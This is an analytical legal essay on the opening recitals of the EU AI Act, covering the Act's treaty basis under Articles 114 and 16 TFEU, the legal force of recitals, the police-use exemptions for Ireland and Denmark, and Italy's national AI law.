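# Recitals 1 to 11 of the EU AI Act: aims, treaty basis and relation to other law

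## What the eleven recitals say and what legal force they have

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covering sectors from medical devices to recruitment. As a regulation, it applies directly in all member states. It opens with a long preamble of numbered paragraphs, called recitals, in which the legislators give their reasons. The binding articles, which lawyers call the enacting terms, follow. The first eleven recitals cover the law's aims, the treaty powers used to adopt it, how far member states can make their own AI rules, and its relation to older laws.

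The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, dates the Act's history from 2018, when the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, adopted an AI strategy and set up a High-Level Expert Group to draft ethics guidelines. The Commission had no plans for a new regulation then, but decided to propose one after the expert group pointed out gaps in existing law, civil society groups demanded binding duties and some companies asked for legal certainty. It published a White Paper in February 2020 and a full draft in April 2021. The Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, reached a compromise in December 2023 and signed the text in June 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

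Smuha calls the Act product safety legislation at heart, with stricter rules for systems that pose higher risks. Article 5 bans some practices, such as harmful manipulation and the scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk AI systems are either part of products that already fall under safety law, such as toys and cars, or stand-alone systems in listed fields such as hiring. Their providers, the companies that develop them or have them developed and supply them under their own name, must manage risks, control data quality, keep documentation and logs, and build in human oversight. Chatbots and synthetic media are subject to transparency duties, and general-purpose AI models have their own rules. Other systems face no new requirements. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

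The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a Regulation in force since 27 July 2026, has already amended the Act once. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those tied to regulated products. The Regulation also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The eleven recitals remain as the legislators adopted them in 2024.

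### The text of the recitals

According to Recital 1, the Act's purpose is to improve how the internal market works, the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states, by creating a uniform legal framework for AI. The Act also aims to increase the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy" AI, ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, protect against harmful effects, and support innovation. The recital adds that the Act ensures AI-based goods and services can cross borders, and thereby prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation".

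Recital 2 refers to the Union's values in the Charter, whereas Recital 6 refers to those in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union and treats the Charter as a source of rights. This difference seems to matter little, since the Charter has the same rank as the treaties.

In recital 3 the legislators justify acting at EU level at all. AI systems circulate easily across borders, some member states had begun to explore national rules, and diverging rules could split the market and leave companies unsure of the law. The legislators therefore base the Act on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the power to align national laws so that the internal market works. For one group of provisions they rely instead on Article 16 TFEU, the power to make rules on the protection of personal data. These provisions restrict three police uses of AI:

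- remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database
- risk assessments of individuals
- biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups, for example by age or religion, on the basis of bodily data

The formal citation at the head of the Act lists Articles 16 and 114 together without specifying which parts of the Act rest on each. Recital 3 makes that distinction, but it contains little factual detail. It gives no example of a national rule and names no member state. Whether such a general forecast is enough for Article 114 depends on the Court's case law.

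Recital 4 lists benefits of AI in more than a dozen fields, from healthcare and farming to biodiversity. Recital 5 is much shorter and covers harm, which may be material or immaterial and may be physical, psychological, societal or economic. This list could matter in practice because Article 3 defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity but does not define harm. An authority unsure whether psychological harm counts will find an answer in recital 5.

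Recitals 7 and 8 make the case for common rules on high-risk systems. Those rules should respect the Charter, avoid discrimination and fit the EU's trade commitments. They should also be clear, protect rights strongly and allow for new products, with particular attention to small companies.

The last group, recitals 9 to 11, concerns other law. Recital 9 ties the high-risk rules to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general scheme for product rules, accreditation and market surveillance. It also preserves existing EU law on data protection, consumers, employment and product safety, and people's rights to compensation, to strike and to bargain collectively. Under the same recital, national rules that limit the use of certain AI systems may continue where they fall outside the Act's scope or pursue other legitimate public interests. Its examples are labour law and laws protecting minors,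 in so far as they are not specific to AI. This is hard to square with recital 1, which a company challenging such a rule would quote because it requires explicit authorisation for restrictions.

Recital 10 leaves EU data protection law in place, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its rights concerning solely automated decisions. Article 2(7), in the Act's enacting terms, contains a matching rule. Under its 2026 wording, the Act does not affect the GDPR, with exceptions for two of the Act's articles, one of which permits the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Recital 11 preserves the Digital Services Act's liability rules for online intermediaries.

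### "Human-centric" and "trustworthy"

Neither "human-centric" nor "trustworthy" has a legal definition. The *Article 3* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act lists 68 definitions, but none for either word. In 2026 the legislators revised the definition of a safety component and added two definitions of company size, but did not define either word. The closest thing to an explanation is recital 6, under which AI should be a tool for people and its ultimate aim should be to increase human well-being.

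The vocabulary comes from policy documents that the legislators cite in recitals 7 and 8. The oldest is the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which the Commission's expert group published in April 2019. The group called AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. It used "human-centric" to mean AI that serves humanity and the common good. The guidelines were voluntary, but under recital 7 the common rules for high-risk systems should take them into account.

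Political backing followed in October 2020. The European Council, made up of the heads of state and government, met on 1 and 2 October and set the goal of global leadership in "secure, trustworthy and ethical" AI. On 20 October the Parliament adopted a resolution with recommendations to the Commission for a framework on the ethics of AI and robotics. The footnotes to recital 8 cite both texts, the first as the source of the leadership goal and the second as a request to protect ethical principles. The European Council's text is mainly about Europe's position in the world and the Parliament's is mainly about limits on the technology, but the phrase "trustworthy AI" was broad enough to cover both concerns.

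Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute criticised this looseness in an article on the draft Act. They argue that the EU conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk, so that a system counts as trustworthy if it meets the requirements for its risk class. But regulators and technical experts judge whether a risk is acceptable, while people's trust in a system also depends on other things, such as their experience of the public body that uses it. People may therefore distrust a compliant system or trust a bad one. The final text gives this criticism some support, since Article 3 defines risk and the duties increase with risk.

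The best reply is that the word "trustworthy" has no legal effect in the Act. A provider's duties depend on its system's purpose and category, not on whether the system deserves trust. The high-risk rules require logs, documentation and human oversight, which give authorities and users some means of checking whether trust is warranted. This seems right as a defence of the legal rules, but it is a weaker defence of the label. A company with a compliant product has every reason to advertise it as trustworthy AI, and Article 3 contains no standard for testing that claim.

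### What a recital can do in court

The *Joint Practical Guide of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission* (2015) is the EU institutions' own drafting manual. Under its Guideline 10, recitals give concise reasons for the main articles, in non-mandatory language that could not be confused with the articles themselves. They must not contain normative provisions (rules). The reasons are given partly so that the parties to a dispute and the Court can tell how the legislators used their powers. The Guide also advises against setting out the legal basis in a recital, because it belongs in the citation. Recital 3 departs from that advice, although without its explanation a reader could hardly tell which provisions rest on Article 16.

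The leading case on the legal force of recitals is *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Communities. Swedish prosecutors had charged three people over the insemination of four cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls. The breed carries a gene for excessive muscle growth, which often makes Caesarean births necessary, and Swedish law prohibited breeding likely to cause suffering. But an EU directive forbade member states to restrict the use of semen from bulls that another member state had accepted after the prescribed tests, and Belgium had accepted these bulls. The Swedish court asked whether the directive's preamble could justify a national exception, since its fourth recital called for breeding animals free from hereditary defects.

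The Court answered that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify a departure from the articles. It added that the recital and the directive did not conflict. The legislators had chosen the prescribed tests to keep out hereditary defects, so the recital explained the article and did not allow Sweden to depart from it.

The same court, now the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), still applies this rule. In *FT v DW* (Case C-307/22), the CJEU (2023) dealt with a patient who suspected mistakes in his dental treatment and asked for a free first copy of his records. German law let the dentist charge for it. The GDPR gives people a right to a free first copy of their data, but its recital 63 links access to the purpose of learning about the processing and checking that it is lawful. The patient wanted the records for a possible liability claim. The Court held that he did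 not have to give a reason, because the articles do not require one, and that the recital could not narrow the right. It also restated the general rule more fully, saying that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from an article or to read it in a way clearly contrary to its wording.

Yet the judges relied on other recitals in the same judgment. They used recital 59 for the context of the right of access and recitals 10 and 11 for the aims of the GDPR. They even relied on the second sentence of recital 63, which mentions medical records, after refusing to let the first sentence limit the right. EU courts interpret a provision by its wording, context and objectives, and recitals are evidence of the last two.

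### Recital 1 beside Article 1

This matters most for the sentence on national restrictions. Article 1 is the binding counterpart of recital 1, and the European Commission's *Article 1* page has nearly the same list of aims but not that sentence. The sentence is also missing from the Commission's *Recital 176* page, where the legislators restate the aims to explain why the EU should act in place of the member states. The table compares these texts with the Commission's 2021 proposal and the first recital of the 2026 amending Regulation.

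| Element | Recital 1, 2021 proposal | Recital 1, final Act | Article 1(1) | Recital 176 | Recital 1, 2026 amending Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better internal market | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Health, safety, fundamental rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human-centric and trustworthy AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Democracy, rule of law, environment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
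| Support for innovation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bar on national restrictions | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The Commission's draft already contained the bar on national restrictions, in almost the same words. The Parliament and the Council added trustworthy AI, democracy, the rule of law, the environment and innovation to the aims in recital 1. The draft Article 1 listed the law's contents but had no statement of purpose. When the legislators wrote one, they included the new aims but left the bar in the preamble. They amended Article 1 in 2026, but only to add mid-sized companies to the point on support for innovation.

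Smuha writes that the Act prevents member states from imposing national restrictions on AI unless it explicitly authorises them. That is a fair account of what the legislators wanted, but the wording comes from recital 1, so a company challenging a national law would have to find an article that supports the prohibition. In *Nilsson*, by contrast, the prohibition on national restrictions was in an article of the directive, and Sweden relied on a recital for an exception. *FT v DW* also makes the company's case harder, because the Court refused to add a condition that the legislators had mentioned only in a recital.

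The company would still have an argument. Article 1(1) makes the internal market part of the Act's purpose, and Article 1(2) describes the rules on selling and using AI systems as "harmonised". But that word could mean either full harmonisation, where member states may neither weaken nor tighten the EU rules, or minimum harmonisation, where they may set stricter ones. Recital 1 is good evidence that the legislators intended full harmonisation, and a court may use it that way where an article regulates the practice in question. Where no article does, recital 1 is probably not enough to defeat a national law.

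## The 2022 dispute over the Act's treaty basis

Recital 1 can keep out national rules only if the EU had the power to pass the Act. The EU may legislate only where the member states have given it power in the treaties, so every EU law needs a treaty article as its legal basis. If the legislators choose the wrong article, the Court can annul the law. The choice can also determine which countries the law binds, because Ireland and Denmark have special arrangements for some policy areas, including police cooperation.

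No treaty article mentions AI. In 2021 the Commission proposed the Act under Articles 114 and 16 TFEU, which let the EU legislate on the internal market and personal data. In April 2022 a Council working party discussed whether the parts that affect the police should instead rest on Article 87 TFEU, which covers police cooperation. It then asked the Council's in-house lawyers for a written answer.

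### How the Court tests a legal basis

The Council Legal Service's *Opinion of the Legal Service* (12302/22, 12 September 2022) starts from the Court's settled test, under which a law's aim and content determine its legal basis. Judges must be able to check both, so an institution's own belief about what it is pursuing does not count. If a law has two purposes and one is dominant, the dominant purpose determines a single basis. Legislators may combine two bases only exceptionally, when the aims are inextricably linked, neither is secondary, and the two articles do not prescribe incompatible procedures. The procedures were compatible here because Articles 16, 87(2) and 114 all prescribe the ordinary legislative procedure.

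Article 114 also applies only where the treaties do not provide otherwise. If a more specific article could support the measure, the legislators must use it.

The Court set the main limits on Article 114 in *Tobacco Advertising* (Case C-376/98), where it annulled a directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising. Branka Marušić's *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* (2025) distinguishes two purposes for which the Court allows the article to be used, removing obstacles to free movement and removing distortions of competition caused by differing national laws. A law may target future obstacles, but they must be likely and the law must be designed to prevent them. The ban on tobacco advertisements on café ashtrays and parasols, for example, did not help trade, even if it improved health.

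Later judgments kept this approach. According to *Liberties' Third Party Observations to the Case C-486/24* (2026), by the campaign group Civil Liberties Union for Europe, the law must genuinely aim to improve the internal market, or respond to national differences that obstruct free movement and so directly affect the market. The Court has been less strict about how legislators explain their reasons. In *Inuit II* (Case C-398/13 P), on the EU's restrictions on seal products, it held that a preamble need only describe the general situation and objectives, and does not have to name the member states whose rules cause the problem.

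### The evidence of diverging national rules

Under *Inuit II*, the complaint that recital 3 is vague largely fails. Marušić thinks the recital draws on the Court's wording. But even a well-drafted recital cannot prove that obstacles were likely, because that is a question of fact.

There was little evidence. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 cited a German advisory body's call for five levels of AI regulation, a Danish prototype for a data ethics seal and a voluntary certification scheme in Malta, none of which was a binding restriction on selling or using AI. There was even less evidence on live face recognition by the police. According to the Council Legal Service, the Commission's explanations indicated that no member state, or possibly very few, had passed rules to permit it. Nor had anyone produced hard evidence that existing police practices would have to change.

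This was probably enough for the Act as a whole, since the Court requires only that obstacles be likely, and several countries were already considering their own schemes. Article 114 alone would have been a weak basis for rules on police face recognition, because a police force scanning a crowd is not trading across borders and there were hardly any national laws on the practice that could diverge.

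### Whether police uses needed Article 87

Article 87(2) lets the EU adopt measures on how police forces collect, store, analyse and exchange information, on training, and on common techniques for investigating serious organised crime. The draft Act limited police use of live face recognition and classed many other police systems as high-risk, so Article 87 was an obvious candidate for the "more specific" article. Statewatch's *Council Legal Service says police cooperation legal basis "is not justified"* wrongly describes Article 87 as one of the bases of the proposal. The Commission had cited only Articles 16 and 114.

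If the legislators had moved all the police rules to Article 87, the high-risk requirements for police systems might not have applied in Denmark or Ireland. Denmark takes no part in new EU laws on police cooperation, and Ireland can choose whether to join them.

The Council Legal Service rejected the switch. It looked first at the draft's stated aims and found that none was public security. The police might gain or lose from the rules, but in an earlier dispute over a directive on road traffic offences (Case C-43/12), the Court had required a direct link to crime prevention or police cooperation. An indirect benefit for public security was therefore not enough.

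The lawyers' argument about the draft's content relied on product safety. The draft set conditions for putting a kind of software on the market, following the model of the law on machinery and medical devices. These conditions included a conformity assessment and the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules. They were the same for a police force and a private company, and they left the decision to use a lawful high-risk system to national law and authorities. Police systems were only one entry in a long list of high-risk uses, and most high-risk systems were classed as high-risk through product safety law. The Act would affect police work, but the Court disregards indirect effects when it determines a legal basis.

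The lawyers' most useful precedent was Case C-482/17, on the Firearms Directive. The EU had tightened the directive under Article 114 after terrorist attacks in Europe, and the Czech Republic argued that the real purpose was to fight crime. The Court upheld the amendment. It reasoned that rules on the safety of goods are essential to the internal market, because differing national rules obstruct trade, and that public security belonged in a law about trade in guns because a gun endangers the public as well as its owner.

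The comparison works well for high-risk systems. A tool that assesses the reliability of evidence is a product that companies sell across borders, and a faulty one can harm people who never bought it. The comparison works less well for live face recognition, where the draft set out when the police could use a system and what permission they needed. Those rules are hard to describe as product safety, and the Legal Service relied on Article 16 for them.

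### The data protection part and how it grew

Article 16(2) TFEU empowers the EU to regulate how member states process personal data when they act within the scope of EU law. Unlike Article 114, it does not require an obstacle to trade, so the limited evidence on national police rules mattered much less. Live face recognition always involves processing biometric data. The EU's existing data protection law for the police, Directive 2016/680, already rested on Article 16, and the draft Act added stricter special rules to that Directive.

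The Council Legal Service still had to explain why Article 87, which also mentions processing information, did not cover the same ground. It cited an Advocate General, an adviser to the Court, who had written in a case on airline passenger data that neither Article 16 nor Article 87 is simply a special case of the other. The citation was selective, since the Court's ruling in that case, Opinion 1/15, required both articles together. The Court did so because the planned agreement with Canada both protected passengers' data and made them available for fighting crime. The draft Act can be distinguished from that agreement, as it limited what the police could do with data and gave them no new powers. But the case shows that data protection does not automatically displace Article 87.

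The lawyers also had to show that the internal market and data protection aims were inextricably linked. They argued briefly that a general framework for AI may include strict safeguards for one especially intrusive system, and that those safeguards are not secondary to the rest. This is the least supported step in the opinion. The legislators could have put the same safeguards in an amendment to Directive 2016/680, which suggests that the link was partly a drafting choice.

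In the draft, the part based on Article 16 covered only real-time identification in public places. By 2024 the European Parliament and Council had extended it to the three police uses in recital 3. They also dropped the words "real-time", because the final Act has a separate rule for searches of recorded material. Recital 40 lists the articles concerned.

| Police use | Provisions | Rule in the final Act | In the Article 16 part in 2021? |
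|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public places | Article 5(1)(h) and 5(2) to (6) | Banned except for listed purposes, with authorisation | Yes |
| Identification from recorded material | Article 26(10) | Allowed in criminal investigations, subject to authorisation and limits | No |
| Predicting whether a person will offend | Article 5(1)(d) | Banned if it relies solely on profiling or personality traits | No |
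| Sorting people by biometric data | Article 5(1)(g) | Banned for inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation | No |

The legislators also tightened the original rule. Police may now use live identification to search for a suspect only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three in the draft. The draft also defined the offences by referring to the EU's decision on arrest warrants, which the Legal Service defended as a drafting technique that avoided a separate annex. The final Act lists the offences in an annex.

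The 2022 opinion does not cover these additions. Its data protection reasoning extends easily to them, because profiling suspects and sorting people by their faces both involve personal data. Its description of the Act as a set of product rules that do not regulate police practice is now less convincing, because the final text bans one form of crime prediction outright.

### Why Ireland and Denmark have exemptions

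Ireland and Denmark have treaty protocols that keep them out of some or all EU law on policing and criminal justice. Data protection belongs to a different part of the TFEU, so without special clauses in the protocols, a law under Article 16 could still have bound their police forces. Recital 38 confirms that the ban on live identification is based on Article 16, and recital 39 leaves other biometric processing under existing data protection law. In recitals 40 and 41, the European Parliament and Council apply the protocols.

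Ireland is exempt from the rules in the table only where it is also outside the underlying EU rules on police or judicial cooperation, while Denmark's exemption has no such condition. Both exemptions cover only police and criminal justice work, so they do not apply to a Danish supermarket or an Irish employer.

Suppose police want to scan a concert crowd for a wanted suspect. In Spain, the Act would require a national law permitting the scan, a purpose listed in the Act, and authorisation from a court or an independent authority, in principle beforehand. The Act imposes none of these requirements on Danish police, although other law still applies to them. The system's supplier must meet the high-risk requirements in both countries, because those rest on Article 114.

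Recitals 40 and 41 exempt Ireland and Denmark from Article 5(1)(d), which bans certain crime prediction systems, only as far as it concerns the *use* of those systems. On that wording, a company still may not sell a prohibited prediction tool in Ireland, even where the Act does not forbid the Irish police to use one.

### A market power used to protect rights

Outside policing, the Act also deals with discrimination, privacy and human dignity, and critics doubt that Article 114, a power over trade, can support rules on all three. If the Act's real aim is to protect rights and the internal market is only an excuse, the *Tobacco Advertising* judgment would count against the Act.

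Marušić takes this seriously but thinks it relies on too narrow an idea of a market. She argues that the Act creates a "common regulated market". Part of this is ordinary market integration, as uniform rules and conformity assessments let companies sell across borders. The rest is limits on companies to protect the public, such as duties on human oversight, data governance and non-discrimination. She finds this desirable but legally risky. Article 114 supports the Act well if protecting rights is incidental to building the market, but less well if it is the core aim. The preamble supports both readings, since recital 3 stresses fragmentation and recital 6 puts fundamental rights at the centre.

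She concludes that Article 114 is not a sufficient legal basis on its own for regulating a market, and takes the addition of Article 16 in recital 3 as confirmation. The recital does not support so broad a conclusion, because it confines Article 16 to three police uses. The legislators relied on Article 114 alone for recruitment software, exam scoring and credit scoring, which all raise serious questions about rights.

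The case law also allows more than the objection assumes. In *Tobacco Advertising*, the Court said that once the conditions for Article 114 are met, legislators may let public health be a decisive factor in their choices. The Court treated public security in much the same way in the firearms judgment, and there seems to be little reason to treat fundamental rights less favourably. The prominence of rights in the preamble therefore does not rule out Article 114 as the Act's basis. A challenger would do better to dispute the evidence that obstacles to trade were likely, or to target individual provisions that do nothing for trade.

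Marušić also worries about how well the Act protects rights, a concern that would remain even if its legal basis were secure. Conformity assessments turn questions of rights into technical procedures, and systems below the high-risk threshold may affect privacy or free expression even though most of the rules don't apply to them.

### Hungary's challenge to the Media Freedom Act

A pending case could test how far Article 114 reaches. The European Media Freedom Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1083, also rests on Article 114 and protects editorial independence and journalists' sources, among other things. Hungary asked the Court to annul it in July 2024 (Case C-486/24). According to the Official Journal notice, *Hungary v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2024), Hungary argued that the law's true aim is to promote democracy and the rule of law, that the text does not make clear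 which market obstacles it removes, and that differences between national rules do not by themselves justify using Article 114. Hungary also objected to rules touching national security and criminal law.

With small changes, most of this could be used against the AI Act, which also has democracy and the rule of law among its aims and names no specific obstacle. Liberties replied that media freedom and a working media market are inseparable. It argued that state favouritism had driven foreign companies out of some countries and made competition unfair, so the protection of rights was secondary to a market purpose. The group has no formal standing in the case, and according to its *How Amicus Briefs Can Help EU Judges*, no other EU country has backed Hungary's position. The Council's lawyers had been more cautious. Agence Europe's *Legal basis of Media Freedom Act is appropriate* reported in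 April 2023 that they accepted Article 114 on condition that the text explained how certain provisions, including those on public media, would improve the market.

The Court may never decide the point, because Hungary could well withdraw the media case. The case was still pending in January 2026, and Hungary's government changed in May. Thomas Wahl's *Hungary* (2026), a chronology of rule-of-law developments up to mid-August, lists neither a judgment nor a withdrawal. The Court has since closed two other Hungarian cases, about funding for Ukraine's armed forces, at Hungary's request, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС удовлетворил запрос Венгрии об отзыве жалоб по финансированию ВСУ* (2026).

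If the Court rules, a decision against Hungary would help the AI Act more than a decision in Hungary's favour would harm it. AI systems are traded goods and services with a conformity procedure, whereas the independence of a public broadcaster has much less to do with trade. The deadline for governments to seek the AI Act's annulment also passed in 2024, so a challenge would now have to come indirectly, for example when a national court asks the CJEU whether a provision is valid.

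### The basis of the 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council cited only Article 114 as the treaty basis for the 2026 amending Regulation. The Commission had proposed this in November 2025, calling it "in line with the original legal basis" (reproduced in *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett*, Riigikantselei [Estonian Government Office], 2025). The Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), also says the basis is the same as the AI Act's. Both descriptions are incomplete because the AI Act also rests on Article 16.

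The omission is defensible for most of the changes. The amending Regulation leaves the three police bans in Article 5(1), Articles 5(2) to (6) and Article 26(10) unchanged, so it does not alter the part of the Act based on Article 16 or the exemptions that depend on it. It has no recital on Ireland or Denmark, and its new rules bind both countries in full.

The new Article 4a is more debatable. It lets many more companies and public bodies process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. It also refers to the data protection directive for the police. A rule on who may process sensitive data looks like a matter for Article 16. The legislators could answer that the 2024 Act already had a narrower version, which recital 3 did not list among the rules based on Article 16. They could also argue that fixing biased systems serves the market for AI.

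The new bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material again raise the question about obstacles to trade. The legislators justify the bans by the harm to victims and the need for clear duties, but give no example of diverging national laws. The bans are probably valid under the firearms judgment, in which the Court accepted that legislators may adapt an existing market law to new dangers without proving new obstacles each time.

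## Italy's AI law and the limits on national rules

Even if the Act's treaty basis holds, member states must still work out what they may regulate themselves. Italy was the first to try. The Italian government presented an AI bill to the Senate on 20 May 2024, the day before the Council approved the AI Act, according to the parliamentary research dossier *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Senato e Camera dei deputati, 2025).

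### The bill and the Commission's opinion

Directive (EU) 2015/1535 requires member states to send the Commission their draft technical rules, including rules on online services, before adopting them. Burelli (2025) explains in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"* that the state must then wait three months. If the Commission sees a conflict with EU law, it sends a "detailed opinion", which extends the wait to four months for rules on services. States have a strong reason to comply, because the Court of Justice held in *CIA Security* (Case C-194/94) that national courts must not apply a technical rule that the state failed to notify.

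Italy notified the Commission of the bill on 2 August 2024, one day after the AI Act entered into force. The Commission replied in early November with detailed opinion C(2024) 7814. The Commission warned that ignoring its objections could lead to infringement proceedings, according to Agrati's *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* (2025).

Accounts of the opinion differ. Burelli worked from a parliamentary record and found formal objections to only two provisions, on data centres and on labelling AI-generated content. Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation*, a law firm summary, lists objections to nearly every major part of the bill. ADVANT Nctm's *Artificial intelligence bill first approval by the senate* and Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe*, also from law firms, confirm several of these objections, so the longer list is probably right.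 Italy had notified only the data centre and labelling provisions as technical rules, which may explain the difference.

The table takes the Commission's requests from Hogan Lovells and most of the changes from Agrati.

| Subject | Bill of 2024 | Commission's request | Law 132/2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI model | Own, wider definition | Use the Act's definitions | Refers to the Act |
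| Public purchasing | Favour suppliers that keep "critical data" in Italy | Limit the term to national security | "Strategic data"; authorities may favour such suppliers |
| Healthcare | Tell patients about AI use, its benefits and its decision logic | Require information about use only | Information about use only |
| Learned professions | AI allowed only for support tasks | Drop limits on systems that are not high-risk | AI use must be "aimed at" support tasks |
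| Courts | AI only for organising work and legal research | Allow AI that does not harm fundamental rights | Judges keep all decisions on law, facts and evidence |
| AI-generated content | Visible "IA" label at the start and end | Remove the overlap with the Act | Deleted |
| Supervision | Two government agencies | Ensure independence | Same two agencies |
| Penalties | Government may set rules on unlawful uses of AI | Align with Article 99 of the Act | Power kept |

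The objection to the labelling rule was the easiest to support. Article 50 of the Act already requires providers to make AI-generated output detectable, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority, to disclose deepfakes. Burelli adds more generally that an EU regulation applies directly, so a national law that repeats it hides where the duty comes from, and one that goes further adds burdens the EU legislators did not choose. The Senate removed the whole article containing the labelling rule.

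The objection about supervision is also based on an article of the Act, Article 70, which requires national authorities to act independently and impartially. Italy had chosen its digital agency, AgID, and its cybersecurity agency, ACN, for this role, and both answer to the government. The minutes in Senato della Repubblica's *Commissioni 8ª e 10ª riunite* (2024) record an opposition proposal for a separate independent authority, but parliament kept the agencies.

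Burelli points out that the data centre clause, by preferring sites in Italy, disadvantages data centres elsewhere in the EU, contrary to the treaty rules on free movement. This problem has little to do with the AI Act. Some senators proposed adding "or of a Member State of the European Union", which would have solved most of it, but the Senate instead made the preference optional. Agrati thinks the clause still invites unequal treatment, and this seems right, because it still allows Italian sites to be favoured.

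The requests on the professions, courts and healthcare are more open to dispute, because a law on what a lawyer or judge may delegate to software partly regulates lawyers and judges themselves. The Commission reasoned that the Act regulates by risk, so a state should not restrict systems that the Act does not restrict.

In *Sugli inviti rivolti dalla Commissione europea all'Italia di modificare il d.d.l* (2025), Salvatore Orlando separates the use of an AI system, meaning running it, from the use of its output, meaning anything people then do with the result. He argues that the EU has no general power over the use of output, so the Commission's three requests were unfounded. The distinction works well for courts, where the Italian rule concerns who decides a case, but less well for a doctor who runs a diagnostic tool and reads the result in one step. The Act also regulates some uses of output.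 Article 86, for instance, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

### What Law 132/2025 contains

The Senate approved an amended bill in March 2025, and the Chamber of Deputies amended it again in June. The final text, Law 132/2025 (*Legge 23 settembre 2025*, 2025), has been in force since 10 October 2025. It has 28 articles, two more than the original bill.

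Parliament added two safeguards against conflict with EU law. The bill of May 2024, *ddl intelligenza artificiale* (2024), referred only to EU law in general, but Article 1(2) of the final law requires courts to interpret and apply it "in accordance with" Regulation 2024/1689. Under Article 3(5), the law "does not produce new obligations" beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models. The Chamber's committee on legislation pointed to this clause in its opinion, printed in Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

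Article 3(5) is hard to reconcile with Article 13, on the learned professions. Article 13(2) requires professionals to tell clients which AI systems they use, and the AI Act has no such general duty. An accountant who drafts a letter with a chatbot and checks it before sending it would normally not have to tell the client under the Act, but would under Italian law. A court could treat the notice duty as a rule about the professional relationship, and so consistent with Article 3(5), or it could use Article 3(5) to narrow the duty. The first reading is more likely, since the second would leave Article 13(2) with almost no content.

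The research dossier by the two chambers of Italy's parliament describes the Italian law as covering matters specific to Italy, points the Act does not expressly address, and points the Act leaves to member states. Much of the law fits that description, since Italy could choose its supervisory authorities, organise AI use in its courts and public offices, create criminal offences and amend its copyright law.

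Article 4 of Italy's law, which requires parental consent for children under 14 to use AI, is a less certain case. Recital 9's example of protecting minors does not help Italy, because that example excludes laws specific to AI. Italy would have to defend the rule under its powers over family law and data protection, or argue that recital 9 gives examples without setting limits.

### Whether the Act covers systems it does not regulate

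The dispute over Italy's bill depended on pre-emption, the loss of a member state's power to legislate because EU law already covers the matter. In a 2021 article, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the Commission's draft covered all AI systems, under a definition wide enough to include much ordinary software, but imposed serious duties on only a few. If EU law pre-empts national rules for all AI systems, states may be unable to regulate those that the EU left without duties.

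One of their examples was France's Digital Republic Law of 2016, which requires public bodies to tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, and to explain the algorithm's main rules on request. Many of the systems the law covers are not high-risk, so the AI Act might displace a French transparency right without replacing it.

The final Act has the same structure. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* (2026), in the Common Market Law Review, treats this as the law's main effect. According to the article, the Act covers nearly the whole policy area through full harmonisation and removes more national power than it replaces with EU duties. The article describes this effect but does not object to harmonisation as such.

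Baldini (2025), in *I confini del diritto dell’Unione nella regolazione dell’IA*, gives a more detailed answer, which he calls selective harmonisation. He divides the field into three parts:

- Sale and first supply: fully harmonised for every AI system, whatever its risk, so states may add no requirements.
- Transparency towards users: fully harmonised for the systems in Article 50, such as chatbots and deepfake tools, although states may add duties for deployers.
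- Other rules on use: still open to the states, subject to the treaty rules on free movement.

Under Baldini's scheme, a government worried about lonely teenagers coming to depend on chatbots could not require developers to pass a national safety test before selling these chatbots, but it could forbid schools to use them as counsellors if it showed that the ban was suitable and necessary.

The first part of the scheme is less certain than Baldini suggests. He relies on Article 1, which describes the Act's rules on selling AI systems as harmonised, and on the aims of Article 114 TFEU. He also writes that the Court in principle does not accept minimum harmonisation under Article 114. Yet the 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive rests on the same treaty power and lets states protect consumers more strictly.

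The Court's judgment in *Philip Morris* (Case C-547/14) also shows that a market law can leave some matters to national rules. The EU's tobacco directive harmonised parts of packaging, such as the size of health warnings. It barred states from restricting compliant products, but only for "aspects regulated by this Directive", and the Court concluded that states could add packaging rules on other aspects. A defender of national laws would argue that safety tests for companion chatbots are likewise an aspect the AI Act does not regulate. The strongest counterargument is that the tobacco directive expressly limited its own effect, whereas Article 1 of the AI Act refers to AI systems in general.

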